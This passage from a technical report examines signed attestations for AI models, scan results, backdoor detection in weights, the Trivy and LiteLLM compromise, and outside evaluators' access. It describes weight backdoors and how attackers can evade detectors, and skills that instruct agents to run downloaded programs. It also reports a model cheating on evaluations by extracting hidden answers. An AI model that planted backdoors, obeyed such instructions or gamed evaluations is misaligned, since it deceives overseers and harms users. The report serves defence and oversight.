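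Alerts are easy to set up but need some adjustment. Large training jobs often crash and restart, so alerting on every failed job would cause constant false alarms. A better alert would check each published weights file and warn the lab if no completed, approved run had produced a file with that digest. This would catch, for example, someone who published weights from an abandoned experiment.

Independent rebuilding is the hardest remedy to apply to AI models, because few outsiders can repeat a large training run. They can more often repeat the steps after training. Liu and Tsai's rebuilds show that an outsider can check a quantized file if the publisher discloses enough settings, and merging an adapter takes far less computation than training the original model. Such checks would expose a back door added during conversion, but not one already in the original weights.

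An auditor who reruns only part of the training may miss tampering elsewhere. Suppose a lab divides a reproducible run into 100 equal segments, commits to the digest of the checkpoint at the end of each, and then lets an auditor rerun five chosen at random. If an attacker altered the training in 20 segments, the auditor has about a 68% chance of picking at least one. If the attacker altered only one, the chance is 5%. Rerunning five segments takes about a twentieth of the original computation, so it is a reasonable way to detect widespread tampering, but it would probably miss a single brief intervention.

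## What a clean security scan is worth

The refund company may also receive several scan attestations with its agent program, none of which lists a problem. It needs to know how much they lower the chance that something is wrong with the program.

### What a scan record claims

The in-toto project has a predicate for vulnerability scans. Suppose a firm called scan.example examines the container image of the agent program and finds nothing. Its Statement might look like this, with invented values:

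```
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "refund-agent-image", "digest": { "sha256": "a41f7c..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "https://in-toto.io/attestation/vulns/v0.2",
  "predicate": {
    "scanner": {
      "uri": "https://scan.example/scanner",
      "version": "4.2.0",
      "db": {
        "uri": "https://scan.example/flaws",
        "version": "2026-11-19",
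        "lastUpdate": "2026-11-19T06:00:00Z"
      },
      "result": []
    },
    "metadata": {
      "scanStartedOn": "2026-11-20T10:00:00Z",
      "scanFinishedOn": "2026-11-20T10:02:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The `db` field identifies the database of known flaws the scanner used, and `result` lists the flaws it found. Each flaw can have several severity ratings, because rating methods differ. *VulnsV2* (García Veytia, 2025) includes a sample record in which one flaw is rated "medium" by one method and 5.2 by another.

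The signer of this Statement claims only that version 4.2.0 of the scanner, using data from 19 November, reported nothing about these bytes on the morning of 20 November. The signer doesn't claim that the image has no flaws, and the predicate has no field for pass or fail. The specification for an older Cosign format suggests that users apply their own rules to the results to decide whether to allow an image.

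The format of a scan record affects how much a reader can learn from it. GUAC, a tool that collects supply-chain records, has its own code for an earlier version of the predicate. According to pkg.go.dev, that code marks `result` as required but omits it when the list is empty, so a clean scan looks the same as a record whose findings are missing. The Cosign format also recorded the command-line options the user gave the scanner, but version 0.2 of the in-toto predicate dropped that field, as a reviewer pointed out to García Veytia.

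The signature on a scan report may not come from the scanner's maker. Trivy's *Cosign Vulnerability Attestation* describes a procedure in which Trivy, a popular open-source scanner, writes its report to a file and the user then signs the file with Cosign. Neither step prevents the user from deleting a line from the report before signing it.

A safety evaluation supports a different kind of claim from a security scan. An evaluator runs the model and judges what it does, whereas most scanners never run the artifact. The two also have separate predicates: Xygeni's *attestation format* lists one for vulnerability reports and another for test results. A scan attestation also differs from a product certificate, which records an outside body's judgement that a product meets a standard.

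### What scanners look for

A vulnerability scanner lists the packages inside an artifact and looks up each name and version in its database. In Trivy's sample record, the scanner examined an Alpine Linux image, found version 2.10.6-r0 of the package manager, and matched it to a critical flaw fixed in 2.10.7-r0. This method can't find a flaw that nobody has reported, and it would have passed the malicious TanStack releases until somebody added them to the database.

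Other scanners examine model files that can run code when loaded. The usual example is pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. A scanner reads them without running them and looks for calls a model shouldn't need, such as one that opens a network connection. The refund model's weights are in safetensors, a format that holds numbers and their labels but no code, so a clean result would be correct but give the company almost no information.

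Agent skills need a third kind of scanner, because a skill can do harm through its scripts or through its text. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes one of each. A calculator skill contained a script that gave an attacker remote control of the machine, using nearly the same code as a known malicious Python package. A skill posing as a Google Workspace helper contained a paragraph telling the agent to download and run a program. Antivirus software has a fair chance of recognising the calculator's script, but a scanner has to interpret the written instructions to catch the other skill.

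### Back doors in the weights

None of these scanners can detect a back door trained into a model's weights, because it changes only the values of the weights and adds no vulnerable package, code that runs on loading or suspicious text.

Other tools examine the weights themselves. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed 20 statistics for each adapter and trained a simple classifier on them. It separated poisoned adapters from benign ones with 100% accuracy on three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, but it had to learn from examples of both kinds.

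*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding a backdoor's trigger without poisoned examples and without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Because any fine-tuning amplifies some tokens, it then compares these scores with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. In tests on two models with fewer than 400 million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

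A clean result from either method would be weak evidence that a large model has no back door. Khilar tested no models much larger than a billion parameters, and cites a study in which detection from weights fell from a perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing scores 0.5. TrojAI, a research programme on detecting such back doors, also concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large models. An attacker who knows how Khilar's method works can defeat it without weakening the back door, and attackers can adapt to other published scanners too.

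Scans also have mathematical limits. Khilar reviews proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a back door that no efficient test of the weights will find. The proofs don't cover attackers who have to work through poisoned training data, which may leave more traces.

Tests that run the model can help. According to Khilar, the best of them found 36 of 41 planted back doors with no false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) combines weight analysis with running the model, and tests this method on models of up to 31.3 billion parameters. It concludes that the method can help investigators decide which models to examine more closely, but can't establish that a model is clean.

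Provenance could make such tests more useful. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download a model typically can't compare it with the original weights. A provenance record identifies the base model by its digest, so an auditor can fetch the right one to use in a method like Khilar's. If the base model already had the back door, though, subtracting that model would hide the evidence.

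### Three scanners on one registry

The best evidence on how skill scanners behave in practice comes from ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, collected the results of three kinds of scanner for 67,453 skills, using the latest version of each on 31 May 2026:

| Scanner | What it examines | Known blind spot | Skills flagged |
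|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | Excessive permissions, undisclosed behaviour | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | The skill's purpose | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | Bundled code it never sees, malware reputation | 32,856 (48.7%) |

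At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69% of all the skills. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. For any two scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged.

Some of this disagreement arises because the scanners flag very different numbers of skills. SkillSpector flagged about half the registry and accounts for 91% of the single-scanner flags. It flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, but because it flagged seven times as many overall, their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if it had flagged all of them. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers, so comparing them is fairer. Their agreement was still poor, at 586 skills when chance alone would have produced about 340.

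The scanners also look for different things. ClawHub's own review system, ClawScan, gives each skill a verdict based on the three scanners' results and other information. Of the 206 skills it judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, while 50 had no flag from any scanner. A registry that relied on SkillSpector alone would have passed nearly all of these skills. Of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan called suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged three-quarters and VirusTotal about an eighth.

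A SkillSpector flag is often for a risk the user may be willing to accept. One skill scored 100 because it copies meeting notes to the user's computer with the user's own login. The skill does this openly, and ClawScan judged it clean.

A language model produced nearly all of ClawScan's verdicts, and Koc and colleagues warn against treating them as ground truth. ClawScan also receives the scanners' results as input, so its agreement with a scanner isn't independent confirmation. The study can show that the scanners disagree, but it can't establish which of them is right.

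In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) used human reviewers to address that question. They used ClawHub data from June, in which a language-model scanner, static analysis and VirusTotal disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%. Two reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and settled their differences by discussion. The reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human attention, a broader category than malware.

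| Scanner | Share of concerning skills flagged | Share of other skills passed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 81.3% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 84.5% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 95.4% |

These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to an archive, and they may not hold for the whole registry. The reviewers' judgements imply that about 39% of the pool deserved a flag, and that 24% did even among the skills that all three scanners had passed.

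The published rates imply that about 23% of the skills passed by the language-model scanner alone would still have deserved a flag, so the other two scanners contributed nothing measurable. VirusTotal may still be useful, since the reviewers were looking for more than malware and the sample was small. But a company that receives three clean scans shouldn't treat them as independent evidence of safety.

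Many flags may also be false alarms. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five. In a separate test, a language model reviewed 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged, checking each skill against the rest of its software project. Only 15 still looked suspicious. This check could miss a carefully disguised project, so the true number may be higher.

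### How far a clean result lowers the risk

To calculate how likely a skill is to be safe after a clean scan, a company needs to know how often the scanner misses malicious skills, how often it passes benign ones, and how common malicious skills are among those scanned. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured the first two for six scanners, using 91 malicious and 50 benign skill tasks. One of the scanners, SkillScan, which combines pattern matching with a language model, flagged 50 of the malicious tasks and 4 of the benign ones.

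Suppose the refund company considers 1,000 skills, of which 50 are malicious. At those rates, SkillScan would flag about 27 of the malicious skills and miss 23. It would flag 76 of the 950 benign skills and pass 874. The company would then have 897 skills with clean results, including 23 malicious ones, so a clean result lowers the risk from 5% to about 2.5%. In general, the remaining risk is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)c)

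where p is the initial risk, m is the share of malicious skills that the scanner misses, and c is the share of benign skills that it passes.

The same calculation for all six scanners gives very different answers:

| Scanner | Malicious flagged | Benign flagged | Risk after a clean result | Share of flagged skills that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues' own | 80 of 91 | 2 of 50 | 0.7% | 54% |
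| SkillScan | 50 of 91 | 4 of 50 | 2.5% | 27% |
| MalBench, with language model | 44 of 91 | 3 of 50 | 2.8% | 30% |
| MalBench, patterns only | 31 of 91 | 7 of 50 | 3.9% | 11% |
| Cisco, static rules | 26 of 91 | 5 of 50 | 4.0% | 13% |
| VirusTotal | 0 of 91 | 0 of 50 | 5.0% | No flags |

VirusTotal flagged nothing, so its 141 clean results do not change the estimated risk. An honest issuer could still sign all of them. The absence of false alarms is therefore not evidence that a scanner is useful unless it also detects some threats.

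The value of a clean scan depends as much on the starting risk as on the scanner. The 5% starting risk used here is an assumption, and real estimates vary widely. Koc and colleagues cite an early audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%, whereas ClawScan later classified only 0.3% of the registry as malicious. At 0.3%, a clean SkillScan result would lower the risk to 0.15%, and about 98% of its flags would be false alarms.

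### Why test results may not carry over

Zhuang and colleagues built 81 of their 91 malicious tasks themselves by adding attacks to popular benign skills. They wanted to cover 16 types of harm evenly, but a few types dominate on real marketplaces, so a scanner that handles those types well would do better in practice than in this test. The researchers also used their own analysis of likely attacks to help write the best-performing scanner's prompt, which may have given it an advantage.

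Samples from real marketplaces can mislead too. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published, 81% of them from two accounts. VirusTotal ranked near the top when they tested scanners on these skills alone, but after they added thousands of generated attacks of many kinds, its detection rate fell by 66 percentage points and it ranked near the bottom. The best scanner designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks that used malicious code but did far worse on attacks that used only instructions.

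Cisco's skill scanner shows how much results can vary for a single product. Besides Zhuang and colleagues, three other studies tested it: *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026). The last column again assumes an initial risk of 5%:

| Study | Malicious flagged | Benign flagged | Risk after a clean result |
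|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 | 1.0% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 26 of 91 | 5 of 50 | 4.0% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 10 of 65 | 0 of 13 | 4.3% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | 6.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |

A clean result from this scanner could be quite reassuring or almost worthless. The studies tested different skills and used the scanner in different ways. *The Devil Wears Markdown*, for example, counted the scanner's alerts, while Zhuang and colleagues used only static rules. A verifier therefore needs the attestation to give the scanner's settings as well as its name, so it is regrettable that the in-toto predicate no longer has an options field.

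The scanner in the top row had a high detection rate, but it also flagged more than half the benign skills in that test. *SkillSentry* (2026) found similar false-alarm rates, from 43% to 54%, for scanners that use language models or agents to judge a skill from its code or description. Its own method runs each skill in a test environment and checks whether a harmful effect disappears when the skill is turned off. The paper reports few false alarms for this method, but running every skill takes more work than reading it.

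Results from a scanner's own makers also deserve some caution. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 5,520 cases and reports that the AI-Infra-Guard scanner, when used with the strongest language models, catches nearly all the malicious cases. The same project supplied both the benchmark and the scanner, so a buyer would want to see an outside test.

### How a scan record ages

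A scan result can become misleading even if the software doesn't change, because people keep discovering flaws. The Alpine Linux image in Trivy's example dates from 14 April 2021, and the critical flaw in its package installer became public on 3 August. A scan in May could not have reported that flaw, though it would still accurately record what the scanner found. Anyone who relied on that record in September would have been running software with a known critical flaw.

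The risk grows with time. Suppose that new flaws affecting the refund company's image are found at random, once every four months on average. The chance that a clean record still matches what a fresh scan would find is then e^(−t/4) after t months, which is 78% after one month and 22% after six.

The date of a scan doesn't show how current the scanner's database was. Somebody can run a scanner today with a database from last spring, and the older Cosign format includes "--skip-db-update" among its example options. In that format the database's version is optional, and Trivy's sample record leaves it blank. The in-toto predicate is better because it has a field for the database's last update, and GUAC's code marks that field as required. A time limit on a scan attestation should run from the date of that update, and the verifier's policy can set its length.

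Skill scanners change in less obvious ways. When a language model judges the skill, replacing the model or editing its prompt can change the result, yet the predicate has no separate field for either. Antivirus results also change as the engines are updated to detect new malware. In Holzbauer and colleagues' ClawHub data, collected around March 2026, VirusTotal flagged 36% of the skills it had scanned, compared with 8% in the May snapshot. The registry had grown about fourfold in between, and the two studies may have counted flags differently, so these figures don't show how much the scanner itself had changed.

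Koc and colleagues recommend that future releases of their dataset include scanner versions, scan times and the versions of any models used. At the time of their study, ClawHub had only proposed signing its scan results. A signature without those details would prove who issued a result, but users could not tell whether it was out of date.

Repeating a scan can be inexpensive. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about $24 on language-model checks of 3,000 skills and their surrounding projects. At that price, a registry could repeat the checks regularly and issue a new attestation each time, so users wouldn't have to rely on the result from the day a skill was published.

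## Who should issue each attestation

A scan result for the refund company's agent program might come from the program's developers, the registry that hosts it, or a security firm with no stake in it. Even if the wording were identical, the company would have different reasons to believe each one. A natural rule is that whoever signs a claim should have observed the fact, gain little by misreporting it, and keep the signing key out of reach of the people the claim is about.

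### Why no issuer meets every condition

The party that can observe the most usually has a stake in the result. The lab that trained the refund model observed the whole training run, but it loses sales if it reports a problem. An outsider has less to lose but sees only what the lab hands over. To see more, the outsider has to work on the lab's premises or have its software run inside the lab's build. It then depends on the lab for continued access, and its tools, and perhaps its signing key, are on machines the lab controls.

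A build platform at SLSA Level 3 comes closest to meeting the whole rule, because it observes the build and keeps the signing key out of reach of the user's build script. But developers are its customers, and it cannot observe anything that happened before the inputs arrived.

| Issuer | What it can see | What might bend its statements | What its compromise would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data, failed runs, internal tests | Sales, deadlines, reputation | False claims about its own products |
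| Build platform | Inputs it fetched, steps it ran, files that came out | Developers pay it, though it cares little about any one build | False provenance for every project it builds |
| Registry or model hub | The uploaded bytes, the account and the time | It wants a large catalogue and few complaints | False claims about the whole catalogue, and perhaps swapped files to match |
| Outside scanner | The files it receives, plus the builder's secrets if it runs in the builder's pipeline | Clients like clean results | Unreliable results for all its users, and stolen credentials |
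| Independent evaluator | The model's behaviour and any records the developer shares | It needs the developer's cooperation next time | Forged verdicts and leaked confidential material |
| Public body | Whatever law or agreement lets it demand | Political pressure | False approvals that many buyers accept without checking |

Evaluators do attract attackers. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

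The build platform should sign the provenance, and the developer should separately sign its decision to release the result. Whoever runs a security scan should sign the report before the builder can remove anything from it. An evaluator should sign its measurements, and the developer should sign a statement identifying the model it supplied.

Choosing who should attest to the deployment is harder, because only the operator knows which prompt, tools and routing rules are in use, and the operator also has the most to hide if they are wrong. The refund company operates its own agent, so it can inspect those settings directly, but its customers would have to take its word. With a hosted model, the provider is the operator, and the refund company would have to take the provider's word.

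### The Trivy compromise

An outside scanner is a riskier issuer than it looks when it runs inside other people's builds. In March 2026, attackers compromised the Trivy scanner and used credentials stolen from its users to reach LiteLLM, a library for calling models.

The incident began in late February. After disclosing a first intrusion on 1 March, Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials over several days without revoking all the old ones at once. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an attacker with a still-valid token could have used it to steal the replacements. That may be how the attacker still had access on 19 March.

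According to the maintainers' advisory, which Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) reproduces, the attacker altered 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy on GitHub's build service, at about 17:43 UTC on 19 March. The attacker also replaced all seven tags of a companion component, setup-trivy, and published a malicious release of Trivy itself, version 0.69.4, at 18:22. The release stayed up for about three hours and the altered trivy-action tags for about twelve. Three days later the attacker published two more malicious versions as container images, which were available for about ten hours.

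A tag is a movable label for a particular state of the code. The attacker pointed old tags at new code, and so reached projects that had used the same version for months and had no reason to expect a change. A project that specified a commit by its hash would have kept getting the old code.

Coopersmith's *Trivy github actions repo compromised, infostealer added* (2026) reports that the altered tags led to a program that stole credentials before the expected scan began. VPNCentral's *Hackers hijacked Trivy GitHub Actions to steal CI/CD secrets* (2026) adds that the normal scan still ran afterwards, so users may have noticed nothing.

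LiteLLM ran Trivy in its own pipeline. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, malicious versions of LiteLLM began to appear on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces these versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Trivy scan, as far as the maintainers can tell. Willison (2026) thinks attackers probably stole LiteLLM's PyPI credentials and published the packages directly.

Reports differ on how long the packages were available. heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026) gives a window of more than five hours, ending at 16:00. The maintainers say PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, and LiteLLM (2026) says that by 16:00 it had worked with PyPI to delete them. LiteLLM has about 3.4 million downloads a day, according to Snyk figures cited by heise online. At that average rate, there would be roughly 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would have been of older versions.

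The maintainers then checked their last 20 versions by hand, had the security firm Veria Labs review them independently, and published SHA-256 digests of the releases they considered safe. The independent review mattered because users had little reason to trust a project that had just lost control of its releases.

### A false report and an exposed builder

A compromised scanner can give a false report, for example by leaving out a flaw. It can also steal the builder's secrets if it can reach them when it runs, which is the harm the Trivy attack is known for. A scan report from an affected pipeline could have been accurate even though the thief was already using the stolen credentials.

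NHS Digital (2026) therefore advised organisations to treat any pipeline that had run an affected component as fully compromised and to reset all its secrets. Repeating the scan with a clean copy of Trivy would have corrected a false report, but it would not have recovered LiteLLM's credentials.

An exposed builder can still lead to false reports later. If the pipeline could sign scan attestations, malware inside it might have been able to sign them too, so a verifier should discard any that the pipeline signed while it was exposed. Those attestations may be hard to find because the in-toto scan predicate identifies a scanner by its address and version, and in this attack the code behind 76 version labels changed without any change to the labels. Recording a digest of the scanner's code would have distinguished the clean runs from the infected ones.

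It is better for the outside firm to download the finished artifact, scan it on its own machines, and sign the report with its own key. A compromised scanner could still issue false reports, but it would have no release credentials to steal. The danger in the TanStack case came from running other people's code where it could get access to such credentials. The firm can't scan files that exist only during the build, but a builder that needs those scanned can run the scanner in a separate job that has no permission to publish.

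### Evaluation results as signed claims

An evaluation produces a claim that somebody must sign, just as a scan does, but the claim is harder to state. METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a good example. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got very different results depending on how it counted those attempts:

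| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A developer that wanted its model to seem less capable, and so less dangerous, could truthfully quote 11.3 hours. So the evaluator should sign the attestation of the result, and it should include the scoring rule and the uncertainty as well as the number.

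METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the published summary. Both sides understood informally that the review was meant to check for confidential information, and METR made no changes to its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public facts. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

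Access is a bigger problem here than money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for such work. But companies do give METR model access and free usage, which it also uses for research and engineering, so an evaluator that had a dispute with a company could lose resources it needs for other projects too.

An outside evaluation also contains claims about things the evaluator didn't observe. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist confirming assumptions the review would rely on. METR could not publish the answers. If Anthropic signed such a checklist, METR could later prove what the company had told it, but readers would still have to rely on METR's judgement of the answers.

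### Evaluators inside the companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some evaluators closer access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other research organisations (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) followed on 16 November.

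The terms vary a good deal, even between evaluators at the same company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conditions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's.

| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | What the company can keep out |
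|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams | No prior approval; Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and some architecture details |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints and training data | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
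| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | One report, under Transluce's editorial control | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

METR is allowed to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified. Apollo and Transluce are allowed to explain how OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that does narrower reviews for Anthropic, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

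Apollo also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", though it concerns what employees said rather than an artifact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal.

METR's work at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope. Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. Its findings may make the models safer, but it is the least suited of the four to vouch for the models to the public.

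These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that the assessors can't read the company's internal chat and that employees not on an approved list can't talk freely to them. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

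Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects to OpenAI's power to approve the assessors' staff. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Some screening is reasonable, since the staff will handle secrets. Control over whom they interview is more damaging, because it limits what they can observe, and readers of the report can't tell what a blocked interview would have revealed.

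Even with generous access, a small team can read only part of the material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security director Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. The three outsiders who investigated OpenAI after its agents breached Hugging Face in July had six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong or missing key details. This is a good reason for a signed evaluation to list what the evaluators did not examine, as Apollo plans to do.

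Even so, this kind of access produces findings. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities.

These arrangements can work without digital signatures, but signatures would solve two practical problems. The first is linking a redacted public report to the full version. An evaluator could include a digest of the full report in the public one before signing it. Transluce plans to give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee could use the digest to confirm that it had received the full report on which the public one was based. The evaluator should add a long random value to the full report before hashing it, so that nobody can guess a few redacted words and check the guess against the digest.

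The other problem is the security of the signing key. METR's staff at Anthropic use Anthropic's computers, and Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides. An evaluator that signed on such a machine would put its key within reach of the company it is examining. The evaluator should take out the finished report, or at least its digest, and sign it on its own equipment.

### Could they confirm which weights they tested?

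The refund company wants to match an evaluation to a file. Evaluators of closed models have usually relied on the developer's description to identify what they tested. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes one test subject as a "near-final checkpoint" representative of GPT-5.3-Codex. That checkpoint's digest would not match the final model's, and calling it representative is a judgement about behaviour.

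METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol refers to the "final checkpoint", which METR accessed through an API. METR had no files to hash, so it had to rely on OpenAI to connect the API to the right model.

Working on site could help assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give assessors access to resources including model checkpoints and source code, depending on what each evaluation needs. Permission to send prompts to a checkpoint does not include permission to read its files. Even if an assessor saw a digest on a company screen, the company's own software would have computed it, and the assessor would need further evidence that the model answering the test questions was running from the same files.

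A developer could narrow this gap with little effort by signing a statement that a given endpoint served the model with a given manifest digest between two dates. The evaluator would use that digest as the subject of its own attestation and state that the developer supplied it. A digest reveals nothing useful about a model's architecture, so even a secretive company could provide one. If the developer later released weights with a different digest under the same name, its signed statement would be evidence of the switch.

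The evaluator doesn't need this help with open weights, because it can download, hash and run the files itself. With closed weights, it still has to trust the developer's statement. Running the evaluation inside a TEE could reduce the need for that trust, as a later section explains.

### What official guidance and law require

In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its G7 partners published guidance on bills of materials for AI. The guidance is voluntary, so a supplier can legally publish an unsigned list or no list at all. A buyer that wants a signature has to ask for it in the contract.

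Some duties in the EU's AI Act involve signatures, but the two documentation duties in Article 53 don't require one. Under that article, the provider of a general-purpose model must document the model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep the documents up to date, and give them to the authorities on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

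The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, go further. Annex IV requires test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Article 47 requires the provider to sign, on paper or electronically, a declaration that the system conforms to the law. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider assesses conformity without an outside body.

These signatures make a person answerable for a statement, but the Act doesn't require anyone to tie them to a digest. A manager could sign a test report in ink, and nobody could tell from the signature which weights the report was about. An attestation would add that link. The refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the company can't rely on the Act to get even the signed test reports.

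OpenAI says its embedded assessments support commitments it made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to ITPro, the company agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

### One issuer or several

Developers have good reason to issue their own attestations, since they know the most about their products and can attest to every release immediately. If a signed statement is false, customers can also use it as evidence against the developer. But a developer can sign a selective account without lying. For example, it can run ten evaluations and publish only the best one, and a verifier who checks the signature will find nothing wrong.

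An outside issuer is less likely to select results in the developer's favour, and it may spot problems that insiders have stopped noticing. But the developer often chooses the issuer and decides what it can see. If several evaluators are available, the developer may choose the most lenient. An outside issuer also gives attackers another target, and LiteLLM would have been safer in March 2026 if it had never run that scanner in its pipeline.

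Requiring several issuers means that an attacker, or a liar, has to corrupt more than one. How much this helps depends on what they share. Suppose that each of two scanning firms has a 1% chance a year of a break-in of its own, and that both use the same open-source scanner, which also has a 1% chance of compromise. Either firm alone then fails with a probability of about 2%. If the two were fully independent, both would fail in the same year with a probability of about 0.04%. Because of the shared scanner, the figure is

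0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01² ≈ 1.01%

The second signature halved the risk, but would have cut it about fiftyfold if the firms had been independent. Evaluators can also share a weakness, for example if they all test through an API that the developer controls.

Having several issuers is most useful when each signs a different fact that it observed directly. For the refund model, the training service would sign the record of the run, the lab would sign the release and the digest of the model it gave the evaluators, and the evaluators would sign their results for that digest. The volunteer who compressed the model would sign the settings they used. If the agent later approved a fraudulent refund, these separate signatures would let the company work out whose statement had been wrong, but a single signature over the whole bundle would not.

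## Deciding what to accept: policy, missing evidence and revocation

The refund company gains nothing from these signatures until its software checks them and rejects whatever fails. According to SLSA, provenance likewise has no effect until somebody inspects it.

A check can also be too easy to pass. Until early 2025, GitHub's verification command succeeded if an artifact had an attestation of any type, according to GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025). A user trying to verify which workflow built a program could have seen the check succeed when the program had only a signed list of its components. The command now looks for build provenance unless the user specifies another type.

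A valid signature justifies accepting an artifact only if the expected issuer signed the expected claim about those exact bytes, recently enough to rely on. The company therefore has to write down its expectations before the artifact arrives, and SLSA describes three ways to form them. A verifier can accept the first version of a package as it is and raise an alert when a later version's provenance differs. The producer can publish the expected values through a channel that an attacker can't easily change. Or the package's name can determine the expected source repository, as in Go, where the name is the repository's address. Accepting the first version is easiest, but it gives no protection if that version is already malicious.

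A registry can check every upload on behalf of its users, though this doesn't help them if someone later breaks into the registry.

According to *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025), a registry's protections don't automatically extend to mirrors, company proxies, re-hosted copies or transfers to isolated networks. A company that keeps its own copies of models needs to check them itself.

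### A signed plan of the steps

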